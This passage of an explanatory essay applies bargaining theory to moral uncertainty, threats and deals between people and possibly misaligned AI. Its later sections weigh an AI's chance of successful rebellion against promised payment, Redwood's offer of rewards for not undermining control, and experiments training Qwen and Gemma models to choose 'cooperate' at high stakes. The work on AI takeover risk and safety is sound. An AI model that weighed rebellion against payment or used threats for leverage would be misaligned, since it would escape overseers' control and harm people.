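If both sides are linear, the gains are x − p and p − x, which can't both be positive. Both sides can then gain from a deal only by avoiding the damage a contest would do. If two equally strong linear sides would destroy a fifth of everything by fighting, each expects 40% from a fight and can get 50% from a deal.

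*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Cotton-Barratt and Greaves, 2023) applies bargaining theory to a single person who is unsure which moral theory is right. Much as in the imaginary parliament, different parts of the person, each committed to a different theory, bargain over what to do. Suppose that if they fail to agree, one part is chosen at random to decide, with a probability equal to the person's confidence in its theory. The table then applies with p as that confidence, so someone who was only 1% confident in the satiable theory would still satisfy it fully. But nobody knows what should happen inside a person when the parts fail to agree, and the result also depends on whether they bargain over each decision separately or over all decisions together.

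### Cautious bargainers and early bargains

Richard Kihlstrom, Alvin Roth and David Schmeidler proved in 1981 that when two sides use Nash's rule to divide something with no risk involved, a side does worse the more risk-averse it is. Suppose two sides are dividing 1 unit and get nothing if they disagree. If both value it linearly, each gets half. If one side instead values x units at √x, it gets only a third. The first part of its share matters most to it, so it concedes more to make sure of getting that part.

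With a third of the resources, the √x side gets 58% of its maximum satisfaction, compared with 71% from an equal split. A side with the value 1 − e^(−1,000x) gets only 0.7% of the resources but is 99.9% satisfied. Weakness in bargaining is therefore most harmful to sides whose values have moderate curvature, because they concede a lot and could have used what they conceded. Roth and Uriel Rothblum later found an exception. If the deal is itself a gamble that could leave people worse off than no deal, a cautious side may be able to get better terms.

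Forethought points out that the outcome also depends on how rich people are when they bargain. The parent from earlier wants 1,000 units for the family and values each unit for a cause a thousandth as much. Suppose the parent and a linear rival bargain over a million units, and neither gets any without a deal.

If the parent starts with nothing, Nash's rule gives the parent 1,000 units, all for the family. If the parent already owns 1,000 units, the family is safe, and the rule gives the parent 500,000 units for the cause. The parent who starts with nothing is too afraid of losing the family's living to hold out for resources for the cause. People who care about both should therefore try to secure their basic needs before they negotiate over the stars, while rivals whose values are linear in resources should want to settle everything now.

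A purely satiable agent may lose bargaining power by waiting. The agent that spends 1% of its wealth a year starts with as much wealth as its rival. If its chance of winning a contest equals its share of their joint wealth, it can wait about 600 years before that chance falls below 0.2%. After that, each year of delay lowers the satisfaction it can bargain for.

### How many galaxies a little weight could secure

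In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, Bostrom described a bargain between parties who never meet. Suppose people try to give a superintelligent AI human values but fail, and it wants paperclips instead. As a precaution, they have also given it a weaker wish for AIs built by alien civilisations to make a "cookie", a small object that takes almost no resources to produce, such as a particular one-megabyte file.

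The AI can't make the aliens' cookies, so it would be willing to do something for the aliens in return for them. The two sides can't talk, so each would have to work out what the other wants and trust it to do its part. This is known as acausal trade. If some of the alien AIs care about the species that build AIs, they might want this AI to leave something for humans as its part of the trade.

In Bostrom's formula from earlier, U = U₁(1 + γU₂), U₁ now stands for paperclips and U₂ for the fraction of alien AIs that make a cookie. γ is again 0.1, and the AI controls 10¹¹ galaxies. If trade raises U₂ from 0 to 1%, it multiplies U by 1 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 1.001. The AI would therefore give up at most about 0.1% of its galaxies, or 10⁸. Bostrom's paper gives the figure as 10⁹, which would be right if γ were about 1.

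Bostrom then supposes that the alien AIs capture only 1% of this amount, that 1% of them have any human-friendly values, and that those values have 1% of the influence over what these AIs ask for. Multiplying by 1% three times leaves 100 galaxies for humans, but the paper's figure is a thousand.

The correction makes no difference to someone who wants one galaxy. Someone with linear values gets a tenth of the paper's figure, but even a thousand galaxies would have been only a hundred-millionth of the total.

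The three factors of 1% are illustrative, and the trade could fail altogether. If U₂ measured the fraction of all regions of space that contain a cookie, and intelligent life were very rare, no feasible trade could noticeably change U₂. If U₂ measured the fraction of all AIs that make a cookie, alien AIs would have a reason to copy themselves to gain influence, and might use up as many resources doing so as they gained. Bostrom suggests counting only AIs that arose independently. The AI might also find that so many others want cookies that the aliens will make them anyway, so it has no reason to trade.

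### Threats

Bargaining can also leave people worse off than if they had never met the other side. In Forethought's example, Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob hands over resources. Whether or not Bob gives in, he will probably think the world would have been better without Alice.

A threat works by changing what happens if there is no deal. In the row of the table where p is 0.1%, the satiable side ended up half satisfied. Suppose the linear side can commit, without losing anything, to respond to a failed negotiation with something as bad for the satiable side as full satisfaction is good. The satiable side's value without a deal then falls from 0.001 to −1. The product of the gains is now largest at x = 0, so the satiable side gives up everything to avoid the threatened outcome.

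Satiable agents that already have enough are also easy to extort. The agent that had 1,200 units and needed 1,000 would pay just over 200 to insure against a 1% chance of losing 600, so someone who could credibly threaten to start the fire with that probability could demand the same sum. A linear agent in the same position would pay only 6.

The worst outcomes come from threats that people carry out. Suppose a view reaches its maximum value of 1 when 0.1% of all resources go to good uses, and loses 1 for every 0.1% that goes to bad uses, with no lower limit. If 1% of all resources go to carrying out threats, the total is 1 − 10 = −9, even if all of the other 99% goes to good uses. In that case, a linear view that weighs good and bad equally would still score 98% of its maximum.

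MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore think that carrying out even a small amount of threats would probably rule out a mostly great future on many views with a ceiling. The exceptions are views that subtract bad from good before applying the ceiling and don't weigh bad much more heavily than good. If people could prevent such threats, bargaining would probably bring about a mostly great future on all the views with a ceiling that they consider, but not on the linear views.

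A law against threats would help satiable values enormously, but MacAskill and Moorhouse aren't sure everyone would accept one or that it would last. They also worry that people with good values may be less willing to make threats, and so could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat. They haven't studied the problem closely, and little public research exists, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them.

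### Broken promises and empty hands

Once the satiable side has given up its claim to 99.9% of the universe, it can't stop the linear side from breaking its promise and taking the rest, but the linear side would gain little by doing so. If a court catches one breach in ten, a fine of slightly more than 1% of the linear side's resources is enough to make a breach unprofitable. If the linear side had promised to give up half of the universe, the same court couldn't deter a breach even by confiscating everything the linear side owned. Small promises are therefore much easier to enforce than large ones, provided the court is strong enough to collect the fine.

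Forethought expects superintelligent AI to make contracts far more reliable and find deals that nobody would notice today. But these improvements don't help a side that has nothing to offer. In the Nash bargain, a side with no chance of winning gets nothing, and a satiable side with a one-in-a-million chance ends up 0.05% satisfied.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) works through a case of this kind. An AI that cares only about paperclips needs zinc, which humans own. It decides whether to buy the zinc or steal it, and the humans then decide whether to pay for a sanction. If the AI expects them to punish theft, buying is its best way to get zinc, so it obeys the law even though it doesn't care about anyone's welfare. The argument holds only if the AI is too weak to evade the punishment, since otherwise it would have no reason to buy anything it could take.

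Animals and future people can't bargain, so their interests depend on someone else caring about them. A minority who cared about digital minds might be able to get them much better treatment by trading with a majority that was merely indifferent. But if only a few people hold power, perhaps none of them will want to make that trade.

MacAskill once thought that, if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is less than 1% of what it could be. The arguments in *Convergence and Compromise*, including those about trade, raised his estimate to nearly 10%, and further analysis lowered it to 5–10%. This is a personal judgement about an average, so it would be consistent with a 5–10% chance of an almost perfect future and an almost worthless future otherwise. With an 80% chance of survival, the overall estimate would be 4–8%. The estimate is low mainly because the best future may be a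 very narrow target, as it is for linear views. Someone who wants only a secure and happy galaxy could reasonably be much more hopeful about the same future.

### AI systems that would settle for little

If satiable agents are easy to bargain with, people might want to build satiable AI systems. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, suggests that it could be easier to give a superintelligence a highly resource-satiable goal than to align it fully with what humans want. Bostrom thinks human values are also quite satiable, since we would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of 100, while an agent that values resources linearly would be indifferent between the two.

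Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* turns this into a detailed proposal. Developers would aim to give AI systems the value 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is wealth in dollars, and then pay them for their work. Suppose a system's goals turn out to be wrong. It thinks a rebellion would succeed with probability r, and that people would keep a promise to pay it with probability q. If failure and a broken promise both leave it with nothing, it prefers to cooperate for a payment of x dollars when

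q(1 − e^(−0.01x)) > r.

A linear system would demand at least the fraction r/q of the universe.

| Chance that rebellion succeeds | Chance of being paid | Payment to the risk-averse AI | Payment to a linear AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | $12 | 11% of the universe |
| 50% | 90% | $82 | 56% of the universe |
| 50% | 51% | $394 | 98% of the universe |
| 60% | 50% | No payment is enough | No payment is enough |

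The $394 is the present value of a stream of payments, about 10 cents a day if the AI discounts the future at 10% a year. Thornley and MacAskill recommend paying far more than the minimum, in case developers misjudge how cautious the AI is or how much it trusts them. An AI with a coefficient 10,000 times smaller would need $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which could still be less than its work was worth.

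They give four reasons for preferring this function to alternatives such as a logarithm. A logarithm has no ceiling, so a large enough prize could always tempt the AI to rebel. An AI with logarithmic values would also take bigger risks as it got richer, whereas one with constant absolute risk aversion accepts the same gambles at any level of wealth. That makes the constant AI easier to train, because developers can tell which choice to reward without knowing how rich it thinks it is. It also seems less likely to reason its way out of its caution, since if it would refuse each of several independent gambles, it would refuse them all together. But too much caution is also a problem, because an extremely risk-averse AI would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than work for a 51% chance of $394.

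The plan's main weakness, shown in the last row of the table, is that an AI sure of winning would rebel whatever people offered it. Thornley and MacAskill hope that earlier, weaker systems would accept payment to reveal their real goals and help make later ones safe. A commenter on Forethought's newsletter objected that paying weak systems to behave might prevent the failed rebellions that would serve as a warning, leaving only rebellions that nobody can stop. The reply was that an AI that revealed its bad goals in exchange for payment would provide much the same warning without the damage.

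The proposed function also has capped gains and uncapped losses, the combination that makes threats effective. In one of Thornley and MacAskill's examples, an AI wants blue paperclips and hates red ones. It would give up a near-certainty of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones. Anyone who could credibly threaten it with that risk could make it do almost anything. Thornley and MacAskill warn developers against combining this kind of risk aversion with an unconstrained goal of maximising welfare, and prefer AI systems whose main aim is to follow instructions within limits.

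Developers could also look for satiable wants that an AI already has. Redwood Research compares these wants to hunger, which is harmless when people can get food honestly but may drive them to steal when they can't. For example, if an AI wants a high score on its task, its developers could promise it that score as long as they don't catch it undermining their control. To find out what would satisfy it, they would look for an offer that it values about as much as a 99% chance of the inexpensive thing it wants most.

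This could backfire if the AI also has an insatiable goal. If nine tenths of its motivation comes from wanting a good score and the rest from wanting power, then once it has the score, it will be motivated mainly by power. It is also hard to get an AI to reveal what it wants. Redwood's author tried a version of the procedure on Claude Opus 4.6, offering charity donations of about $50, and the model said it didn't think it had hidden preferences of this kind, which may be true. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* notes that researchers disagree about how coherent AI systems' goals are, if they have any.

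Training an AI to be risk-averse is difficult for a different reason. Developers can train it only with small sums, while a real chance to take over the world would be the largest gamble. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained the language model Qwen3-8B to make cautious choices at low stakes and then tested it at astronomically high ones. Before this training, the model chose the safe "cooperate" option 2% of the time. Training on worked examples raised this to about 70%, training on pairs of better and worse answers to 52%, and adjusting the model's internal activations to 39%.

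That is a large effect across 98 orders of magnitude, but 70% is far too low for safety. If an AI had ten opportunities to rebel and declined each with a probability of 70%, it would decline all ten less than 3% of the time. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method isn't yet a reliable failsafe.

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried describing the kind of agent they wanted instead of training on examples of the test. They wrote short "constitutions" with statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". They gave a constitution to one copy of a model and trained another copy to respond the same way without seeing it. If the training worked, the second copy would take a sure $40 over a coin flip for $100, but prefer a 75% chance of $600 to a sure $5.

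The experiments covered four models, two from Qwen and two from Gemma. When the questions came in a new format, such as asking the model to act through a software tool, the best Qwen students made the right choice 90% and 95% of the time. Models trained directly on the original format did so 46–57% of the time. On the Gemma models, however, direct training did as well or better, and the larger Gemma student was too cautious on every question near the point of indifference. The questions also concern imaginary money, so a model could answer them all correctly and still behave differently if it had a real chance to seize power.

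As a side effect, the training made all four models more inclined to prefer sooner rewards. That could make some bargains more expensive, because developers may have to wait years to judge an AI's safety research before paying for it. An AI that would accept $394 today would need about $633 in five years if it discounts at 10% a year, and about $3,000 if it discounts at 50%.
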